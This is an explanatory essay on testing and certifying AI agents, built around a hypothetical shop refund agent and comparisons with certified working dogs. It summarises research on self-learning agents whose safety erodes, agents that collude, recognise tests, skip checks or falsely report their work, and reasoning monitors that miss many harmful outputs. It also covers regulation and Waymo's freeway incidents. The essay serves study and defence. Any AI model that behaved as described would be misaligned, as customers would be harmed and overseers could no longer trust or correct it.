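Other forms of self-improvement also made agents less safe. A coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it stored strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Another system changed its own workflow to write three answers and combine them, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer even when it was harmful. Agents that built and reused tools did so unsafely in 65.5% of tests. Extra safety training did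 little to repair a model that had trained itself on its own data, raising its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

An agent can become less safe even when it learns only from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models gather experience from such tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. In a web browser, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the memories of the harmless tasks with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the longer input.

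The proposed explanation is that an agent learns from records of successful work how to proceed, but rarely when to refrain. None of the models recovered with more experience. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but made the agent refuse more legitimate requests, so the shop's agent could turn away honest customers.

An agent can also learn to skip a check that it rarely needs. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a small model could solve mathematics problems directly or use a coding tool for a small penalty. After five rounds of easy problems that didn't need the tool, one version's use of it on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while its accuracy on easy ones hardly changed. If one refund claim in 50 were hard, a 14-point fall in accuracy on hard claims would lower the agent's overall accuracy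 by less than 0.3 percentage points, and the shop probably wouldn't notice.

If fifty copies of an agent shared a memory, a bad lesson learned by one would spread to all of them. Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game in which colluding paid off if enough of them did it, and let each agent see how the others had fared. Training against collusion helped at first, but collusion spread again over the next rounds when two or four colluders were enough to succeed. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding.

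Customers' ratings can make matters worse, because people tend to reward an agent that gives them what they want. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading memories and then simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 85% to 89% over three rounds with this feedback, but fell from 84% to 81% without it. The rates started high because of the planted memories, so the change over the rounds matters more than the level. Safety guidelines plus a tool for correcting memories cut one model's third-round rate from 83.1% to 26.9% on questions, but only from 90.4% to 81.7% on tasks that used tools.

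### How much of this is the learning?

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools with frozen copies that couldn't. The study used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the frozen copies failed none. The learning agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

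The score of 316 to 0 exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the learning agent would fail and its frozen twin would pass. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the learning agents failed 32% of the time and the frozen ones 24%. Even this gap may be too wide, since the researchers were looking for failures caused by learning. The results are still good evidence that learning adds to the risk, perhaps raising the failure rate by a third.

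Failures were most common when agents had written their own tools. One agent created a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Such an error is easy to miss because the agent's later reasoning can look sensible. A program that monitored Kimi's written reasoning caught 70.9% of harmful outputs overall, but only 54.8% of those involving tools and saved procedures. It also wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe runs.

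Checking what an agent saves can reduce harm in later sessions. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), all 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures, and 15 carried harm into a new session of harmless tasks. The researchers then added a program that cut unsafe steps from each procedure before the agent saved it, and ranked procedures by risk when the agent looked for one to reuse. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. These agents had also worked on deliberately malicious tasks, and all used the same model, so the figures don't predict how often an ordinary shop would have this problem.

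The refund agent has little to gain from learning on the job, since the returns policy is already in writing. It is simplest to let the agent remember an open case and delete its notes when the case closes. If the shop wants it to learn more, staff should approve each general lesson, and the shop should keep a frozen copy of the agent that decides the same claims without paying them. A growing number of disagreements between the two would show that the lessons are changing the agent's decisions, though staff would have to work out which copy was right.

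### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour or in the cases it receives. The shop can watch for it by tracking the incoming claims, the agent's actions, how often staff override its decisions, and the confidence it reports. For example, more claims might include photographs, or the agent might check the courier's records less often, as with the neglected coding tool.

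Suppose the agent normally approves 70% of its 2,000 daily claims, or 1,400. If claims are independent, the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 20. An alarm set at three standard deviations would sound below 1,339 or above 1,461 approvals, and would sound falsely about once a year.

| Period | Normal approvals | Typical variation | Effect of 20 wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
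| Day | 1,400 | 20 | 1 standard deviation: almost never sets off the alarm |
| Week | 9,800 | 54 | 2.6: sets it off about a third of the time |
| 30 days | 42,000 | 112 | 5.3: almost always sets it off |

By the end of the month, the shop would have paid 24,000 pounds on those claims. Real claims also vary with the season, so the alarm would need wider limits and would take longer to go off.

Some changes don't affect the totals. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but now does so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. The paper suggests also monitoring the agent's stated reasoning, but accepts that this doesn't prove what its real reasoning was. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead compares the agent's actions: which tool it chooses, what it enters into the tool and in what order it works. It then checks separately whether the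 difference affected safety or the result. This distinction is useful in the shop, where the agent can safely look up the order before the returns policy but can't safely skip looking up the order.

Monitoring overrides and the agent's confidence can miss errors. Staff can override only the decisions they look at, so a fall in overrides may mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped checking. An agent that has learned a bad rule may apply it with complete confidence. The shop should have staff check a random sample of claims every week, including ones no monitor has flagged.

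The drift detector in *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scored 0.92 for discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing, but the test set was artificial and may differ from real traffic. When the researchers passed its warnings to the models, the models' behaviour improved only modestly. Alarms should therefore go to a person or to software that can stop payments, not just to the agent.

### Falling back on something simpler

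Aircraft engineers can use software that is too complicated to verify by pairing it with a simpler system that they can verify. A monitor switches to the simpler system before the aircraft leaves the range in which that system can recover. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), using the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new main flight controller and a backup that used control laws from the older 747. ASTM International's standard F3269 sets out a similar practice, called run-time assurance, for aircraft with complex functions.

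The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup still has time to recover. If the backup needs 300 metres to pull an aircraft out of a dive, the switch has to happen above that height. For the refund agent, the monitor should act before the agent reaches its hourly spending cap, so that some money is left to refund honest customers.

The shop's backup could be an ordinary script that refunds orders the warehouse has already scanned in and sends everything else to staff. If the script handles 1,200 of the 2,000 daily claims, staff decide the other 800, which takes 40 hours a day at three minutes each. The shop could probably manage that for a day or two, but not for a month, so it also needs a plan for repairing or replacing the agent.

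This method works best when software can measure the danger, for example by tracking an aircraft's height or the amount of money leaving an account. Software can't measure whether a customer deserved a refund, which is why the shop needs the agent. The fallback therefore limits large, visible failures, but the agent could keep misjudging individual claims without triggering it.

### Rules on systems that keep changing

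ISO/IEC TS 8200 sets controllability requirements for continuous-learning systems in addition to its general ones. It defines stability as how far a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a stated period, within a tolerance that suits the business. A system stops being stable when these change, whether its next state is safe or unsafe. So an agent that seems to have improved has still changed, and its operator has to find out how. ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) adds planned maintenance and retraining to deal with drift, and records that let an auditor trace each version.

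Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later work. An agent would be in such a loop if it refused claims from one postcode, recorded them as fraud and then learned from that record. The Act sets no numerical limit on bias, but the duty is worth copying, like those in Article 14. Under Article 43, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the maker defined it in advance and included it in the original assessment.

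The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked this idea out in more detail for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the maker can't release it under that approval.

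The arrangement makes sense because the regulator and the maker agree on the pass mark before anyone knows the result. It works better for a device that reads one kind of scan than for a general agent, whose next version may change in ways nobody thought to list. A plan for the refund agent should therefore cover few changes and send all others back to the assessor. The entries below are invented.

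| Change | Allowed without new approval | Needs new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same supplier and model family, after 30,000 replayed claims without a harmful payment, all stop and pressure tests, and 3,000 checked real cases | A different model family, or any failed test |
| Memory | Notes on an open case, deleted when it closes | General lessons, saved procedures or tools the agent has written |
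| Tools | A read-only link to a courier's records, after tests with false and missing records | Anything that can pay, issue vouchers, delete records or reach the open internet |
| Surroundings | A change to the returns period, after 500 affected claims | Compulsory photographs, a new language or product recalls |

The plan should also name the person who can authorise each change, keep the previous version ready for at least 30 days, and specify when the shop must return to it. For example, one harmful payment in the 3,000 real cases could require a return. The approval should expire after a year even if nobody has knowingly changed anything, because after four small permitted changes the shop may be running a combination that nobody has tested as a whole.

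### Waymo's good record and the construction zones

Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's taxis were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But the cars had trouble with freeway construction zones, so in May Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how the cars responded to them. The recall of nearly its whole fleet followed in June.

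The problem came back in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the Highway 101 incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

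California's ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways covers both the company's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, 2026). By the end of November, it had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

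Waymo said that the incidents the DMV cited had caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not have included them. A car could drive into every closed lane it came across without adding to that count until it injured someone. Even a count of all wrong turns would be a poor measure of how a car handles construction zones if it were averaged over every mile, because most miles don't contain one. Suppose a car meets an active freeway closure once in 100,000 miles and enters one closure in ten. It would make this mistake only once in a million miles, but workers at each closure it met would face a one-in-ten chance of the car driving in.

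Despite the incidents, the record is still strong evidence about ordinary driving. The DMV sensibly removed only freeways from the operating conditions and left the cars on city streets. Waymo could also withdraw its whole fleet from freeways, a useful form of control that a company with thousands of human drivers would find harder to match.

To return, Waymo has to give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. More miles of ordinary driving won't provide that evidence. If the DMV wanted to know that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake. Waymo would have to stage most of them in simulation or on a closed track, because testing on public roads would endanger the people the ban is meant to protect.

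## Which criteria for trained animals and people can be applied to AI agents

The proposal to certify AI systems in the same way as trained animals comes mainly from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which ethicists and lawyers have looked for familiar examples of things that already act on their own in war.

### The case for borrowing

In a Duck of Minerva essay, Heather Roff compares weapons that learn to the US Navy's dolphins and sea lions, which she chose because they work out of their trainers' sight. A dolphin hunting mines in open water has to follow its orders and adapt to changing conditions without further directions. Its trainer makes sure it has the right training, certificates and assignments, and also needs certificates and supervision. Roff argues that a weapon that learns, unlike a bomb in a warehouse, would also need continual training in real surroundings, as well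 as limits on how long, how far and where it operates.

The Navy's animals find mines and recover objects, and mostly don't attack anything, so their good record is little evidence for whether a learning system should choose targets. Roff accepts that a weapon that decides on arrival whether to fire could override the commander's earlier decision to send it.

In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, the ethicist Baker compares autonomous weapons with military dogs and mercenaries. Some special forces train dogs to attack anyone armed and send them into buildings with cameras ahead of soldiers. Baker knows of no published objection to this except concern for the dogs. Baker (2021) uses the same comparisons in *The Robot Dogs of War* to argue that common objections to autonomous weapons are overstated, misguided or dependent on outside circumstances. For example, Machiavelli feared that mercenaries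 would seize power, but Baker replies that national armies are at least as tempted to do so.

It is fair to ask whether an objection to AI would also rule out something people already accept. But a mercenary's main motive is usually easy to guess, whereas an AI agent's learned goal is hard to find out. Animal weapons have also caused accidents. Baker describes an American project in the Second World War to drop bats carrying small firebombs over Japanese cities. Some armed bats got loose at a US base and burned a hangar and a general's car.

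Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers can rely on a system they can predict, even if nobody can explain its decisions. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has smelled food and will try to reach it. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better than Wood does but predict Buddy's behaviour less well. Wood therefore wants military AI systems to have dedicated "handlers" who know them well. *War Elephants* (2024) similarly proposes specialist "AI Operators", modelled on animal handlers. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a kind of trust that depends only on predictability or reliability and can therefore apply to any artefact.

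Wood is right that prediction doesn't require an explanation. The shop's screening program can learn that gift-card orders go wrong without an explanation of why. But Wood assumes that the system doesn't learn while in use and its handler has time to get to know it. He walks Buddy every day, while the shop's duty manager sees only a few of the agent's 2,000 daily cases.

### What a dog's certificate is worth as evidence

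*Florida v. Harris* concerned Aldo, a police dog who alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck in 2006. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. When Aldo later alerted at the same truck again, the officer found nothing of interest. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, Aldo's one-year certificate had expired before the first stop, and the officer had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

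Florida's highest court required the police to produce full records of a drug-detection dog's work in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It considered controlled tests better evidence because the examiner knows where the drugs are, whereas an officer in the field usually doesn't find out when a dog has missed some. A defendant may still argue that the test was too easy, that the handler cued the dog or that the conditions were unfamiliar to it.

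This reasoning is sound for dogs but weaker for the refund agent. Staff can investigate a real refund and usually find out whether the shop owed the money, so records of real work can reveal the agent's errors. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The shop should therefore give a random sample of checked real cases at least as much weight as a certificate.

The Court was also only deciding whether an alert gives the police good enough reason to search, and an officer still has to look in the truck afterwards. When the refund agent approves a claim, the money may leave the account without anyone checking the claim, so the shop needs stronger evidence than the Court did.

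### The case against borrowing

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) compares autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals. Crootof, a legal scholar, considers animals the best match in many ways because they act independently and sometimes unpredictably, they can't learn the laws of war, and people manage the risk by training them extensively and limiting their use.

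Crootof nevertheless rejects the animal comparison as a basis for law. International law has almost no rules on animals that fight, so there are few to apply to machines. It's unclear, for example, who would be responsible if a war dog accidentally carried explosives under a school bus. The comparison also exaggerates a machine's independence, because its owner can rewrite its software or make it wait for approval, and an enemy may be able to hack it and take complete control. Thinking of a single animal also makes it harder to imagine a network of sensors and drones, or malware that copies itself.

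The lack of law matters less to someone writing tests, since armies and police forces have detailed rules for testing dogs. An assessor can adopt some of these rules and drop others. Wood (2026) defends this approach in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, which starts from human-animal teams and removes whatever doesn't fit AI.

Crootof's point about rewriting software is only partly true of an agent that learned its behaviour. If the refund agent has learned to trust any photograph, the shop can't correct a line of code to fix it, and retraining may change other behaviour too. Matthew Hipple, a US naval officer, makes a similar mistake in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* when he calls human control over such machines "virtually total". But the shop can remove the agent's access to the payment account, a kind of control that a dog handler doesn't have.

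The objection about networks and copies is the most serious. Engineers can reproduce a working machine at once, while each dog needs its own difficult training. Hipple counts this as an advantage, but copying a machine also copies its faults.

### Five assumptions behind the dog rules

The rules for dogs depend on facts about dogs that nobody needed to write down.

| Assumption | Working dog | Refund agent |
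|---|---|---|
| One lasting individual | The same dog comes to work every day and usually changes slowly | The shop runs fifty copies, and the supplier can replace the model overnight |
| A familiar kind of mind | Trainers have long experience of what frightens and tempts dogs | It writes like a person but may fail for reasons that wouldn't affect one |
| Failures that don't occur in every copy at once | Another dog may find what the first one missed | A claim that fools one copy will probably fool the others |
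| Limited speed and reach | It can bite only people it can run to | It can pay thousands of people before anyone notices |
| No understanding of the test | It may learn where rewards usually are, but not what a certificate is for | It may recognise the test and act accordingly |

The shop can make some of these assumptions more accurate. A spending cap limits the agent's speed and reach, and a contract that fixes the model version makes the agent more like a lasting individual. Using a second model for some decisions makes shared failures somewhat less likely. But the shop cannot reliably stop a capable agent from recognising tests.

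Pilots and soldiers understand their tests too, but their employers have other reasons to trust them. Crootof notes that military training relies on a recruit's common sense and basic morality, and that soldiers also face legal punishment. An assessor can't assume that an AI agent has the same common sense, or that punishment would deter it. The same score on an airline's annual check is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a pilot.

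### Pass marks and false alerts

A detection dog can have one limit for missed explosives and another for false alerts, and separate limits work just as well for an agent. The shop needs one limit for harmful payments and another for refusing honest customers.

The pass mark for dogs is based on the assumption that they won't all fail at once. A dog that misses one sample in 20 can still be useful, partly because other dogs and guards may find what it missed. A refund agent with the same error rate that handles 2,000 cases a day would get 100 wrong, and its copies would probably make the same mistakes. The agent therefore needs a much stricter limit on errors and far more trials.

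An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one kind of case. If four customers a day return a gift that someone else bought, the agent could get all of those cases wrong and still be 99.8% accurate. The Department of the Air Force tests dogs on each odour separately, and the shop should test the agent separately on each kind of claim. The Department also lets handlers train with an aid called True Scent but bans it from certification tests. Similarly, the shop can use invented claims for practice but should certify the agent on real past claims wherever it has enough of them.

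SWGDOG, an American working group on detector dogs, has a double-blind assessment for dog teams, so that an examiner's expression can't reveal the answer. An agent can instead get clues from a file name such as "fraud_test_17", so testers have to remove clues from the files as well.

For the refund agent, the amended criterion could require 30,000 claims without a harmful payment, 1,500 honest claims without a wrongful refusal, and at least 59 claims of each kind without an error. Handling 59 claims of one kind without an error shows only that the agent gets fewer than 5% of that kind wrong, so the shop should use more trials for any kind where an error would be costly.

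### Obedience under pressure

The gunfire test relies on trainers' familiarity with the kind of mind they are testing. They know that loud noises frighten dogs and can reasonably expect a dog that tolerates gunfire to tolerate a slammed door.

No single test is known to serve the same purpose for AI agents. The *PropensityBench* tests showed that different models are sensitive to different kinds of pressure, so an agent that stays within its rules under a deadline may still break them after six failed payments. The shop can still test its agent under pressure, but it has to find out which kinds affect that agent.

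The shop should judge the agent by what it does, as an examiner does in the gunfire test, and not by whether its messages sound calm. It could require the agent to handle 1,500 claims under each kind of pressure without breaking a payment rule, including some kinds that the assessor keeps secret from the developer. The assessor should also check the agent's conduct on the busiest real days, in case it recognised the tests and behaved differently during them.

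A dog that fails the gunfire test can't work at all, but if the agent issues unauthorised vouchers under pressure, the shop can remove its access to vouchers and let it continue with tasks whose tests it has passed.

### Calling off an attack

When a dog is already chasing someone, its handler has to rely on its obedience, so call-off tests measure whether the dog obeys a spoken command. The tests are also based on the assumption that the speed and reach of any harm are limited, since one disobedient dog can injure only the people near it. That assumption doesn't hold for the refund agent, because fifty faulty copies could pay hundreds of people in a few seconds.

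But the agent can pay people only through software that the shop controls. Crootof's point that people can sharply restrict a machine's independence therefore applies here, and it is a good reason to set a stricter standard for the agent than for dogs. The shop should require that payouts stop even if every copy of the agent ignores the command to stop. The nearest equivalent for a dog is a muzzle, which works whether or not the dog obeys.

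The agent's obedience is still worth testing, because the shop may have forgotten to block some other way the agent could cause harm. The test should also include stop commands from people with no authority. A patrol dog has to bite when its handler orders it to, and the agent should likewise keep working when a customer writes "stop all refunds".

The amended criterion has three parts. All payouts must stop within four seconds of an authorised command, whether or not the agent cooperates. The agent must also obey the command in 3,000 trials for each phase of a case, with the payment block turned off. Finally, it must ignore unauthorised commands in another 3,000 trials.

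### Certifying the pair

Testing a dog and handler together assumes that each remains the same individual and that they get to know each other. The shop has six managers and fifty copies of the AI agent, so there are no fixed pairs. Copies with the same model, instructions, memory and tools don't need separate accuracy tests, but every manager needs a test.

People can cause a failure even when the technology is well understood. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Wood also doubts that explanations from the system would have prevented the mistake.

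In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) thinks testing an AI model's reliability works fairly well when people can check its answers, as when it identifies a vehicle. For plans and predictions, Pfaff wants armies to judge the people, AI and other tools as one system. Most refund decisions can be checked, so the shop should first test the agent's accuracy on its own and then how well the managers supervise it.

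One useful test would be to give a manager 100 past claims, ten of which the agent got wrong, and ask them to choose 20 to check. Choosing at random would catch two of the errors on average. A manager who catches eight has learned something about where the agent fails, as Wood has about Buddy. Managers should repeat the test after a model update, since what they learned about the old version may mislead them.

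The certificate should specify the agent's version, instructions, memory and tools, the managers who passed, and how many copies each may supervise. If the supplier sells the agent to another shop, the Air Force's rule for dog teams is a sensible one to follow. A team's certificate applies only at bases under the commander who authorises its searches, but a commander elsewhere may accept it in writing after reviewing the team's file. The second shop could likewise reuse the first shop's test results, but would have to check that they cover its own customers and returns policy before approving the agent.

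### Periodic retesting

Yearly retests are designed for a person or animal that remains the same individual but loses skills without practice. An AI agent doesn't forget how to handle late deliveries after 30 days without one, but a model update can change the agent's behaviour at any time.

The Supreme Court was reasonable to tolerate Aldo's expired certificate because he was still the same dog and his handler trained with him for four hours a week. A shop couldn't make the same argument for an AI agent after a model update, because the old version's good work is weak evidence of how well the new one will perform.

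Roff's call for continual training therefore doesn't apply well to an agent whose model stays fixed. Such an agent doesn't need practice to keep its skills, and further training would produce a different agent that needs new tests. The shop needs to keep testing the agent, especially when its customers or policies change.

The Air Force also requires a new demonstration when a dog changes handler. For AI, tying retests to changes like this is more useful than scheduling them by date. The shop should repeat the relevant tests before any change to the agent's model, instructions, stored lessons or tools takes effect, and keep the yearly expiry date only as a backstop.

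### Records

Record-keeping is the easiest of the six criteria to adopt, because software can record every payment and tool call automatically, whereas a dog handler has to write down each day's work. The main difference is that one record can't be assumed to belong to one individual, so the shop needs a separate record for each version of the agent and has to note which version handled each case.

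A large record can still be misleading if it leaves out important cases. Aldo's handler recorded only alerts that led to arrests, so the records couldn't show how often Aldo alerted and the officer found nothing. A shop that investigates only complaints would have a similar gap in its records, so it should also record the results of random checks.

An Air Force examiner who leaves an odour out of a test must state the omission in the report and explain it. AI tests should follow the same rule, since a reader may otherwise assume that an untested kind of claim is safe. The shop should record these omissions and any signs that the agent recognised the test, and keep everything needed to run each case again. The payment software, not the agent, should record payments.

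### Honesty, which dogs don't need

The dog criteria omit honesty, which matters a great deal in an agent. Wood's 2026 article draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's ideas of trust fall into two groups. "Performance trust" concerns whether someone is capable and reliable, and "moral trust" concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. Dog certificates mainly measure performance. A dog can give a false alert, but an agent can also write a report claiming to have done a search that it never did.

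An agent can make false statements about its work, and reporting on that work is often part of its job. The shop therefore needs a seventh criterion, under which testers compare the agent's statements with independent records. They should include cases in which a payment fails without an obvious error message, and check whether the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The shop could require 1,500 such cases without a false statement. The testers wouldn't need to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, because a customer who waits for money that never arrives is worse off either way.

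### Tests that no dog could take

An agent is easier to test than a dog in some important ways, because testers can save its state before a decision and rerun the decision with one detail changed. Suppose a shop's agent approved a doubtful claim after reading a manager's note that said "good customer". The shop could repeat the decision 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the agent approved the claim 90 times with the note and 30 times without it, the note clearly had a large effect.

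Nobody can replay a dog's search like this to find out whether its handler cued it. A model's output is often partly random, though, so the shop needs to replay the decision more than once, with the same model version, instructions, memory and responses from other software. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the shop can no longer repeat the decision.

Testers can also run far more trials with an AI agent than with an animal. A dog searching for 20 hidden samples every day would need more than four years to complete 30,000 trials, and it would age and learn during that time. Copies of the refund agent don't get tired or remember the previous claim. Fifty of them could handle 30,000 claims in about seven hours at 43 seconds each, although people would need much longer to check the decisions.

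Researchers with full access to a model can inspect and alter its internal activity. Wood points out that handlers have no such access to an animal's mind. So far, though, researchers have found warning signs this way only for failures they already knew about.

Explanations of a model's decisions can also be misleading. Wood describes an image-recognition system that highlighted the parts of a dog photograph it had used as evidence for each label. It highlighted almost the same parts for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". An assessor can use a warning sign in the model's internal activity to choose which cases to test next, but shouldn't skip tests because that activity looks normal.
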